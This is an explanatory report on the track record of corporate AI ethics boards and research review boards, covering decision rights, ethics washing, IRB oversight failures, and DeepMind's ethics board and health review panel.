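# Corporate AI Ethics Boards and Internal Review Committees: Their Track Record

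## What these bodies are and how to judge them

A corporate AI ethics board is a group of people whom a company asks to judge whether it should build, sell or release particular AI systems. It may also be called a council, panel or review committee. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines it broadly as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Microsoft established an ethics committee to review new services in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (Euronews, 2021), a Reuters story based on interviews with the three companies' ethics chiefs. A few years earlier, the companies had launched chatbots and photo-tagging tools with few safeguards and dealt with misuse or biased results in later updates.

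Medical and psychological research has for decades had a similar body, the institutional review board (IRB). Where US federal rules apply, an IRB must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The law defines what an IRB reviews and what it may forbid. For most corporate bodies, the company under review writes those rules and can change them or close the body down.

### Four kinds of body

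An advisory council consists of outsiders, often academics or lawyers, who give a company advice that it is free to ignore. Google's short-lived 2019 council had eight members, and the one at Axon, a police equipment maker, had eleven. Outsiders feel less pressure from the company's internal incentives, as Schuett and colleagues point out, but they know only what is public and what the company decides to share.

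An internal review committee consists of employees or executives who examine a product, a sale or a research project before it goes ahead. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes its work as setting standard procedures for decisions and approving and monitoring AI projects, and warns that a committee may lack the expertise for a particular case. As insiders, members hear about things early and know whom to ask, but senior management can disband the committee, and members have little protection if they make themselves unpopular.

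A responsible-AI team is a group of staff employed to find and reduce harms from the company's AI. They test models for bias, document how systems work and log failures, but they usually cannot stop a launch. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work. In the earlier studies, individual advocates did most of the work and had to improvise. From about 2023, researchers began to find dedicated roles, such as AI ethics specialist and policy analyst, though training and support from employers remained uneven.

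A committee of the board of directors can in principle overrule anyone in the firm, because directors can replace the chief executive. Few AI companies have clearly given such a committee the job of overseeing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks and found board-level risk oversight at only three. Directors also tend to work part-time and to depend on what management tells them.

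Two well-known bodies do not fit any of these descriptions neatly. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on social media posts, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors.

### What a body may do

Decision rights are what a body may do by rule. They run from weak to strong, and Euronews has an example of each of the stronger three:

- See information: the body may read test results or project plans.
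- Advise: the body gives an opinion and somebody else decides.
- Require changes: Microsoft's panel cleared a voice-copying product in 2021 on several conditions, one being that the company verifies the consent of the person whose voice it copies.
- Delay: Google's company-wide council held back new services that read emotions.
- Refuse: IBM's board turned down a client who wanted customised facial recognition.

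Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* and obtained details of eight internal review boards. Five could stop a model: one by majority vote, one by unanimous vote, one through its co-chairs and two by consensus. All five were in health care or finance. The other three, including the only board at a technology company, had no decision power. Eight boards are too few to generalise from, but the pattern makes sense, since banks and hospitals had regulators and risk departments long before they had AI.

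A board's power depends partly on its voting rules and on who can overrule a refusal. Requiring a unanimous vote to approve makes a board strict, but requiring one to refuse leaves it close to powerless. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding. An external body can bind the company by contract, but if the company breaks the contract, the worst legal consequence is having to pay. Ten of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined earned at least half marks for explaining how they decide to go ahead with a model, but their published rules often left unclear who held the final say or a veto.

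### What makes a right usable

An ethics board or review committee can have a strong formal right but never be in a position to use it. Schuett and colleagues group the design choices under responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Whether a body can use its rights depends mostly on four practical matters.

The first criterion is how members are appointed and removed. A company that picks every new member can steer the board over time, so Schuett and colleagues would let the board choose new members itself after the initial appointments. They would allow a member to be removed only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never for their decisions.

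What a board knows depends on its agenda. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. Hadley and colleagues describe some boards that examined every model, some that read only the documentation, and one that looked at only what developers chose to bring. Under that last arrangement, the people with the most to lose from a review decide whether it happens. Even a willing company can overwhelm a board with information. Schuett and colleagues mention important facts buried in long documents, and suggest that members build relationships with a few trusted employees and cross-check what management tells them.

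A company that pays board members directly can use the payments as leverage. Axon paid its council members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta instead funds its Oversight Board, which has had an annual budget of $20 million, through a trust and several years in advance.

Publication is the last of the four. Axon's council published annual reports. The Oversight Board publishes its rulings but keeps its minutes private. Members who aren't allowed to speak publicly have little leverage when the company ignores their advice.

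Schuett and colleagues think good design can achieve only a limited amount. They see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work other parts of a company already do, and they think most of its value depends on who sits on it.

### Example: one launch, four bodies

Suppose a company plans to sell insurers a tool that listens to telephone claims and flags callers who may be lying. The launch date is 1 March.

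In November the responsible-AI team tests the tool. It wrongly flags 5% of honest callers who grew up speaking English and 12% of those who did not. The team recommends postponing the launch but cannot order it. The vice-president who sponsors the product has already promised it to two customers and keeps the original date.

In January the internal review committee reads the team's findings. Under its charter, no product used to judge individuals may ship without its approval. The committee approves the tool on two conditions: insurers may not reject a claim because of a flag, and the engineers must close the gap in error rates before the tool ships. That work takes them until May.

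The advisory council meets in December and June. The company writes the agenda, and in December it leaves off the tool, which detects lies by voice. Members learn of it in June, a month after the launch, and several object to detecting lies this way at all. By then the company is telling insurers in its sales brochure that independent experts advise it on responsible AI.

The directors' risk committee could order the chief executive to withdraw the product. But the quarterly summary it receives has only one line on the product, "approved with conditions", and the committee takes no action.

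The review committee here was a constraint, meaning that it caused the company to stop, delay or change a launch, sale or project against the wishes of that work's internal sponsors. The council served as cover, meaning that the company cited it as assurance even though it lacked access or power, or the company had set its advice aside. The directors' committee and the team were neither, although the review committee would have had no basis for a decision without the team's test.

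Small changes in the rules would have changed the outcome. If the committee had reviewed only what developers submitted, the tool would probably have gone on sale in March with its faults uncorrected. If the council had received the test results in December and had the right to publish its opinion, the company would have had to deal with the objection before launch.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to any real case, and several of them have a trap in them.

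1. Did the body know in time? Learning of a product after the contract is signed, or from the press, counts as no.
2. Could it refuse? This concerns the written rule, and whether anyone could override it.
3. Did it use its power? A board that has never refused anything may have seen only good proposals, or may approve whatever it sees.
4. Did the outcome change? A refusal counts for less if the sponsors had already lost interest, or if the company later sold the same thing under another name.
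5. Did the body survive? Closure soon after an objection is a bad sign. Long life proves little by itself, because a board that never objects gives nobody a reason to close it.

Researchers have perhaps neglected the fifth question most. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a comparative case study from 2026, points out that work on AI governance often overlooks what happens when ethical authority inside a company weakens.

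### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when they believe it uses ethics bodies to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing what it does. After Google dissolved its 2019 council, the researcher Ben Wagner described the practice as "an attempt to pretend like you're doing ethical things" in the Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019). According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), a company can use it to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would force it into real concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics as helping the company's reputation while product plans, release cycles and partnerships determine its decisions.

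The charge combines a claim about effects with a claim about motives. Outsiders can use the five questions to test the claim about effects. They can rarely prove motives, but they do not need to, because a council founded by well-meaning executives can still end up as cover.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing moral reasoning altogether because companies have misused it. The paper defends moral philosophy as a way to weigh competing policies, but this defence does not extend to any particular board.

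A more practical reply is that advice can work without a veto. Schuett and colleagues list ways this can happen: a board can publish its decisions, members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can put pressure on management. One might add that managers have less reason to hide a project from a board that cannot block it.

Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, think a purely advisory role no longer convinces anyone, even though two of them work for the business consultancy BCG. They want the head of a review board to sign off on every AI project, and the board to have a veto and the right to announce both its recommendations and whether the company followed them. Six of the 17 practitioners Hadley and colleagues interviewed also named enforcement as a problem, especially where the review board could not stop anything.

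The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because nearly everything on Schuett and colleagues' list depends on publicity or on people whom the company would struggle to replace. Advisers have a fair chance of influencing a project when they learn of it early and may speak about it openly. Advisers bound by a confidentiality agreement may have no option left but to resign.

### Why the public record misleads

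Outsiders hear about a council's collapse because its members write open letters and reporters call, but they usually don't hear when a committee turns down a sale. Google's cloud division rejected a financial firm's lending project in October 2020, and the public learned of it eleven months later, when Reuters interviewed the company's ethics staff. The same story first disclosed a refusal by IBM. Executives responsible for ethics chose to describe every refusal in the story, which is how each became public.

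The IBM case shows how little such a disclosure settles. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client wanted facial recognition that could detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's board of about 20 department leaders declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. The board therefore knew about the request in time, evidently had the power to refuse it, and did so. But it is unclear whether anyone at IBM badly wanted the sale. The account in Euronews comes from the board's own co-chair. About six months after the refusal, IBM announced that it was giving up its face-recognition service altogether, so it may have had less to lose by refusing.

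A review board's successes are hard to see even inside the company. Hadley and colleagues found that almost nobody could say how to measure them, because a harm that never happened leaves no evidence. One finance board used the absence of public failures as its measure, but a company can avoid public failures through luck as well as care. An interviewee said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because the usual performance measures did not count the harms they had prevented.

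News coverage makes these bodies look worse than they are, while companies' own accounts make them look better. Official documents only partly correct these distortions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give theirs to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may be stronger or weaker than its framework. A framework sets out who may refuse a launch, but it doesn't show outsiders whether anyone has ever refused one.

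## How research review boards work, and how well

Under federal law, an institutional review board can stop a study even if the institution running it objects. Yet the boards' record shows that much can go wrong even with strong formal powers.

### Why the boards exist

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute to record how syphilis develops, and enrolled hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers withheld it from the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the present system of review boards to that scandal in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Its earlier report, *Scientific Research* (1996), also names the injection of live cancer cells into elderly patients in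 the 1960s and radiation experiments during the Cold War.

The National Research Act of 1974 required any institution that wanted money for biomedical or behavioural research from what is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set up a review board. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1991 HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared regulation based on these principles. They revised it heavily in 2017.

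This history still shapes the boards. Because the government had paid for the abuses, Congress made review a condition of government research funding. The boards protect research participants and hardly anyone else because participants were the victims of those abuses.

### What the Common Rule requires

HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) is the text of the revised rule. The clauses most important for a comparison with corporate bodies cover six topics.

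A review board may approve a study, require changes first, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to reply. It judges every study against fixed criteria: the researchers have minimised the risks, the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, the selection of participants is fair, participants give informed consent, and the researchers protect participants' privacy.

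The board can suspend or end an approved study that departs from its requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm. It must also review riskier studies again at least once a year.

An institution's officials may block a study that its review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. A university president who wants a grant therefore cannot overrule the board's rejection. Like a corporate review committee, the board is internal, but a regulation outside the university's control makes its decisions binding. The rule leaves a gap because it does not forbid a sponsor from taking a rejected study to a different board.

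**Membership.** A board needs at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A full review requires a majority of members to attend, including a non-scientist. The unaffiliated member does not have to attend, as GAO points out, so a board can approve a risky study with only insiders present. Members may not help review a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer the board's questions. But the institution chooses the members, and the rule gives them no fixed term or protection against removal.

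The board must keep minutes showing who attended, how the vote went, why the board rejected a study or required changes to it, and what members disagreed about. Federal inspectors may read the minutes, but the rule doesn't require the board to publish them.

**Enforcement.** Institutions that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for research on people sign a written promise to follow its rules, called a Federalwide Assurance. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small HHS office, can demand corrections or suspend the assurance, which cuts off the institution's federally supported studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a parallel system for drugs, medical devices and other products it regulates, whoever pays for the trial. Its rules give boards the same power to approve studies, require changes or reject them. The FDA can bar a deficient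 board from approving new studies.

### One study, from submission to suspension

In a hypothetical case, a university psychologist has a federal grant to test a chatbot on 200 people with depression. She sends the review board her protocol, recruitment advert, consent form and plan for responding if a participant mentions suicide.

An anonymous survey might have been exempt from review. One experienced board member could have reviewed a study no riskier than daily life or a routine medical examination. This study is riskier, so the full board meets. A member who owns shares in the chatbot's maker answers two questions and leaves the room.

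The board requires a clinician to be on call day and night and bars the psychologist from recruiting her own patients, who might find it hard to refuse her. She revises the protocol, and the board approves it about six weeks after she first submitted it. That would be an ordinary wait. A 2019 RAND survey cited by GAO found an average wait of about 44 days at university boards for studies that needed a full review.

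Two months into the trial, the company updates the model behind the chatbot. The psychologist needs the board's approval before she moves participants to the new version. She gets it, but the new version misses several messages about self-harm and one participant goes to hospital. She reports this, the board suspends the study, and the university notifies OHRP.

The board has protected 200 people from the new version, but in the same week the company releases it to the public as a wellness app that anybody can download. No review board looks at the release because the company has no federal grant and makes no medical claims that would bring in the FDA.

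### How often boards refuse, and how much they differ

The government does not count how many protocols review boards reject. Boards tell the federal registry roughly how many they have reviewed, but do not have to report rejections. Researchers who have followed studies through review have found that boards seldom reject them but very often ask for changes.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Lee Green and colleagues, describes how a team had to submit the same observational study to boards for 43 primary care clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, although the study did not qualify for exemption. Ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites wanted at least one resubmission, mostly to reword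 the consent form, and only 12% required any change of procedure or substance. Two sites insisted on provisions that increased the risk to participants. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

Every site applied the same federal rule to the same protocol, so the differences came from the boards. For a low-risk study, the main effect was lost time, though a researcher might reasonably wonder whether boards miss other problems while editing consent forms.

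### The fake device

Review boards disagreed in the same way about a riskier study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a report to Congress, describes an undercover test by GAO investigators. They invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk". The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards, which are not part of any institution that conducts or sponsors research.

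One board unanimously approved the protocol after asking for minor edits, mainly to make the consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. According to its minutes, members thought the device was "probably very safe". They accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a search of the agency's online database would have shown that it was false. They never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

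The other two boards caught the protocol's problems by asking ordinary scientific questions, such as where the animal data were, and they asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado. It agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

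The investigators also created a fictitious review board that used a mailbox as its address and advertised "Fast Approval!" HHS listed the board in its public directory. A real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. HHS officials told GAO that they did not check whether registrations were factual and would not think it worthwhile even with more staff.

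The test shows that boards with identical legal powers can reach opposite decisions about a dangerous proposal. A sponsor who learns which board is most lenient can send its next proposal there. The test cannot show how common bad reviews are, because it covered only three boards and the investigators had picked ones with light paperwork.

### Does review protect people?

Review boards probably protect research participants, but nobody has measured how much. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that neither the Office for Human Research Protections nor the FDA had assessed how effective boards are at protecting participants. Inspectors check whether a board follows procedure, but there are no validated measures of whether its decisions are good. The effect of boards is also hard to isolate because they are only one of several safeguards.

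Some failures come to light years later. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT, at 22 US sites, assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, all within accepted guidelines. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group, while a potentially blinding eye disease was more common in the higher-oxygen group. In 2013, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) concluded that the consent documents approved by the lead university's board had left out reasonably foreseeable risks. OHRP put its compliance action on hold while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. It was still finalising that guidance in January 2023.

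In another case, OHRP received a report in 2021 that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Investigators found problems across the institution, including in how its ethics board reviewed proposals, according to a STAT report republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society. The inquiry took up most of the compliance staff's time, which suggests that the office can handle few such cases at once.

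Members do not always obey the rule on conflicts of interest either. In a 2015 survey of academic board members, cited by GAO, a quarter of those who said they had faced a conflict had voted on a protocol it affected. A fifth had not always disclosed the conflict, down from 45% ten years earlier. Companies that copy the rule can expect the same problem, probably in a worse form, since every employee has an interest in the employer's success.

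Federal inspections of research review boards are too rare to catch many of their problems. From fiscal 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year and reached about 13% of the organisations that run boards. The Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven a year, less than 1% of the boards it oversees, although its inspections are more thorough. Only 4% of the FDA's inspections found problems serious enough for official action.

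### Boards that charge for review

Universities still run most review boards, but independent boards, many of them run for profit, have taken over much of the reviewing of research on new drugs. Independent boards made up 2% of registered boards in 2021, yet their share of the drug research in FDA data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of that rise by closing university and hospital offices. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021.

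Sponsors like independent boards because they are fast. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions reported about 18 weeks. Independent boards can pay their members and meet several times a week, whereas university board members are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs. Federal policy also helped independent boards by requiring many multisite studies to use a single board.

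A board that depends on fees may want to please its clients. Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that pressure for profit or speed could distract boards from harm to participants. Boards try to limit this pressure by keeping sales staff out of meetings and forbidding members to own shares in the company. GAO found a lack of evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions. But it did not show that commercial boards decide worse than university ones, and two of the three commercial boards in the undercover test performed properly.

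The lesson for AI companies is that fees can influence even an external board, especially when the client can easily switch to another one.

### Federal oversight since 2025

The offices that supervise the boards have become weaker. HHS ended its expert advisory committee on research protections on 31 March 2025 (OHRP, *SACHRP Committee*). The government then dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, effective 18 July, after six months in the post. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged funding for a new staff member to study problems in the revised Common Rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the cuts, says OHRP has about 10 staff left, compared with about 40 at full strength.

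OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, its enforcement statistics, shows the effect. The office had 11 active cases in the last quarter of fiscal 2024 and two in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. It had three in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, all of them responses to allegations rather than routine checks. Complaints about research on people rose from 25 in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 to 47 a year later. Fewer cases alongside more complaints and fewer staff look like a loss of capacity, though an office can also close cases for good reasons.

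OHRP told GAO in December 2025 that staff reductions were slowing its work on the 2023 recommendations. The FDA has done more, and now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. It found that these boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but received less than 5% of its inspections. GAO closed its recommendation on measuring effectiveness because HHS had consulted experts about possible methods, though it adopted none. Some of that advice came from the committee that HHS has since abolished.

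The rule may also change. HHS's regulatory agenda includes a revision that would exempt more low-risk studies, make small changes to approved protocols easier and clarify what counts as "undue influence" on participants. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, quotes the department's argument that clearer rules would "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". Avi Blizovsky (2026) notes in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan* that HHS also concedes in the agenda entry that some studies would receive less oversight. As of early October 2026, HHS had not published the proposed wording, so nobody could say which studies would no longer be reviewed.

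### Why most product work escapes review

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, and research at institutions that choose to apply it more widely. It does not cover a company that funds its own tests of a recommendation system on its users. Facebook's emotional contagion study drew wide attention to this gap in 2014.

Funding is only one condition for the Common Rule to apply. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company comparing two versions of a button usually wants to know only which sells more, so its test would fall outside that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the rule also does not cover studies using records stripped of names and other identifiers. A hospital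 could therefore supply such records to train a diagnostic model without any board weighing the patients' interests under the rule. The briefing notes that some critics think AI has made it easier to identify the people in these records, and it suggests that Congress consider whether present protections suffice when researchers use personal data to develop AI.

The gap in federal oversight can extend to surgery. In 2009 a real company sent GAO's invented board a surgical trial that was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. As Kutz told Congress, the fake board could have authorised the new test site without registering with any federal agency.

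### Why reviewers ignore harm to society

Even for studies it covers, the rule excludes a large class of risk from what boards should weigh, namely "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy.

The clause sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study of policing or immigration because its members dislike the policies that the results might support. Five people at a university are also poorly placed to predict how people will use a finding.

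The exclusion keeps boards from considering much of what worries people about AI. Suppose researchers want to photograph 500 volunteers to improve face recognition in poor light. The board will ask whether the volunteers understand how the team will store their pictures. It should not ask whether police forces will use the method to identify protesters, even though the protesters may face far more danger than the volunteers. A company that copied an IRB exactly would get a body that protects the people who test a product but doesn't consider the people affected by its sale.

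### Stanford's attempt to fill the gap

Stanford University built a separate process for these wider harms. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The university's institute for human-centred AI agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review. No law required the review, so the panel's influence came from this funding condition.

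Applicants write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world, and how they will reduce each risk. A faculty panel from several disciplines reads the statement and can send it back with questions until the panel is satisfied. The review happens before the work starts, when the design is still easy to change.

In that first year the panel considered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey of participating researchers, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

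These results are encouraging but tentative. The survey was small, so the margin of error on the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. Researchers were judging their own behaviour, and some may have hoped for more grants from the same institute. The evaluation also provides much more evidence about advice that applicants accepted than about what happens when a team refuses to change a project. Still, more than half of the academics surveyed reported changing their plans because they had to write down who might be hurt. A company could introduce the same condition for internal research budgets now.

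### Calo's consumer review boards

The legal scholar Ryan Calo had already proposed review boards for companies in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), which he called a thought experiment. He observed that companies were studying their customers in ever more detail and could use what they learned against them. An academic who wanted to run a similar experiment would usually have to go before a review board. Calo suggested that companies set up small internal boards, with members from varied backgrounds, to review these studies under principles modelled on the Belmont Report.

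Calo thought companies would benefit in return. A board might catch a project before it became a newspaper scandal, and regulators might be more lenient with a company that followed its board's advice.

The most practical objection to review boards is the number of experiments. A large online service may run thousands a year, and a board that tried to read every protocol would either bring the business to a halt or stop reading them properly. Companies could exempt trivial tests and save full meetings for risky ones, as the Common Rule does. But someone would have to sort the tests, and a product team has a strong incentive to describe its own as trivial.

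In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Michelle Meyer objected to the focus on experiments. She described an "A/B illusion", in which people tend to be more suspicious of a company that compares two versions of a service than of one that imposes a single untested version on everybody. If only experiments need approval, a company can avoid its board by launching without a test, and its users may be worse off. To prevent this, a consumer board would have to review launches as well as studies, which is a much larger job.

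Independence is harder to fix, because the board would depend on the company, as any internal committee does, and no inspector would read its minutes. If regulators treated companies with boards more leniently, the problem would get worse, because even a board that approved everything would give its company legal protection.

The Obama administration's draft privacy bill of 2015 would have let companies use personal data in ways their customers would not expect, as long as a "Privacy Review Board" supervised the work. The Federal Trade Commission would have had to approve each board. Congress never passed the bill.

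## DeepMind: the promised ethics board and the health review panel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. DeepMind has since had an ethics board that it kept almost entirely secret, an outside panel for its health work, an internal committee for its research and, more recently, councils that approve new models. Only the health panel left a detailed public record.

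### The ethics board of 2014

As part of the purchase, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI technology. It also agreed not to let anyone use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes, according to a 2015 article on the Israeli website Madan. Neither company announced the board, and the public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. DeepMind's leaders later confirmed that the board existed and presented it as one way the company was trying to lead on ethics.

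Google and DeepMind disclosed very little else. In 2015 Suleyman would not discuss who sat on the board, how its members were chosen or what powers they had. Three years after the purchase, DeepMind still refused to confirm that the board had ever met. The Guardian had asked both companies about the board many times and received one answer on the record, according to an extract from the newspaper's article posted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2017). Google was more open about another council of the same period, which advised it on Europe's "right to be forgotten". It named that council's members and held the meetings in public, although Google's chairman and chief legal officer led them.

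The board may have done useful work in private, but outsiders cannot answer any of the five questions about it. DeepMind cited the board as assurance while refusing to say whether it had met. That comes close to using the board as cover, though outsiders cannot show that it lacked access or power.

DeepMind's managers later sought legal independence from Google, and discussed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Either might have given DeepMind directors who could refuse instructions from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, seven years after Google bought DeepMind with the promise of an ethics board. A board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

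### The health panel's terms

DeepMind Health, a unit that worked with National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Britain, announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, which has few early symptoms and can kill. Streams used a standard NHS formula rather than AI, though DeepMind hoped to add AI later. The unit also did AI research on eye scans and radiotherapy planning.

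The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. Suleyman personally chose the nine members. None had worked with him before, and many had never met him. They elected Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, as chair.

Panel members set their own agenda and had their own secretariat. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers had taken some convincing. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year, which it could spend on outside experts without asking permission. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. Members were unpaid, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

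Under these terms, the panel could see information, advise and publish, but could not block a product or a contract. The terms were still unusually generous for an advisory council. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised them in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

### The Royal Free's patient data

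The panel's hardest case began before the panel existed. On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google's British subsidiary. In October and November, the trust sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test Streams. *New Scientist* criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and that November the trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a clearer one.

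The panel considered this the most important matter before it and hired a specialist lawyer, Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve. DeepMind gave him unredacted contracts. Wainman concluded that DeepMind was only a "data processor", which handles data on another organisation's instructions. The Royal Free was the "data controller", which decides what the data is for and carries most of the legal duties. Wainman found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence.

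The panel therefore treated any breach of data protection law during testing as the hospital's responsibility and declined to comment further. It had no authority to review the hospital. Despite its nearly complete access to DeepMind, it left open whether the hospital should have told patients about the tests.

In the same week, on 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients about how their data would be used. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) reported breaches of at least four of the Act's principles.

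The ICO did not fine the Royal Free. The hospital signed an undertaking to change its practices, and Streams could keep using the data in the meantime, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. A later audit by the law firm Linklaters found the hospital's use of Streams lawful but recommended further improvements.

The ICO agreed with the panel's lawyer that the hospital was the data controller, so it ruled against the hospital and not DeepMind. DeepMind still admitted publicly that it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had neglected its accountability to patients and the public. "We got that wrong and we need to do better," it said.

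### What the panel changed

The panel had more influence on the product. It hired a security firm, which found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind Health's systems, ten of low severity and one of medium. It also hired ergonomics consultants, who noticed that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves. They also wanted DeepMind to improve a yes/no button labelled "Will you see this person", which experts thought staff might misread.

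A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that DeepMind Health had replaced the button with three clearer options and had fixed, or planned to fix, the security problems. It had also set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers to advise it. The panel had criticised the company's weak public engagement in 2017 and now thought this area had improved most.

The panel also encouraged DeepMind to publish its hospital contracts, but it deserves only part of the credit for that practice. DeepMind had already published its Royal Free contracts when the panel's first report recommended publishing all future ones. The changes the panel encouraged were real improvements, but DeepMind Health had little reason to resist most of them. As far as the two reports show, none of the panel's advice stopped or delayed a launch.

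The panel asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive dropped its commitments. It urged the company to find ways to make its promises hold in either case. It also questioned a statement on DeepMind's website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", since a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel wanted DeepMind to explain exactly what the promise meant, though it did not think the cloud was unsafe.

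The panel wrote 12 principles so that it could judge the company more systematically. They covered topics such as privacy, evidence and reasonable profit, and DeepMind Health agreed to assess itself against them every year.

The panel's terms also changed. Members would receive £6,157 a year, because unpaid work was hard for anyone without an employer willing to donate their time. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Members also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. This gave DeepMind time to prepare a reply but no power to prevent publication. The appointment rule was a more serious weakness because it let the company control who joined.

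### How the panel ended

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, and promised that patient data would stay under the hospitals' strict control. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind then confirmed it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form, because a body focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

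The explanation is plausible, since most of the panel's members came from British health care and public life. But DeepMind could have added members from other countries, and it had just recruited three new reviewers. The transfer also made the panel's questions about Google more urgent, but the panel closed before it could pursue them.

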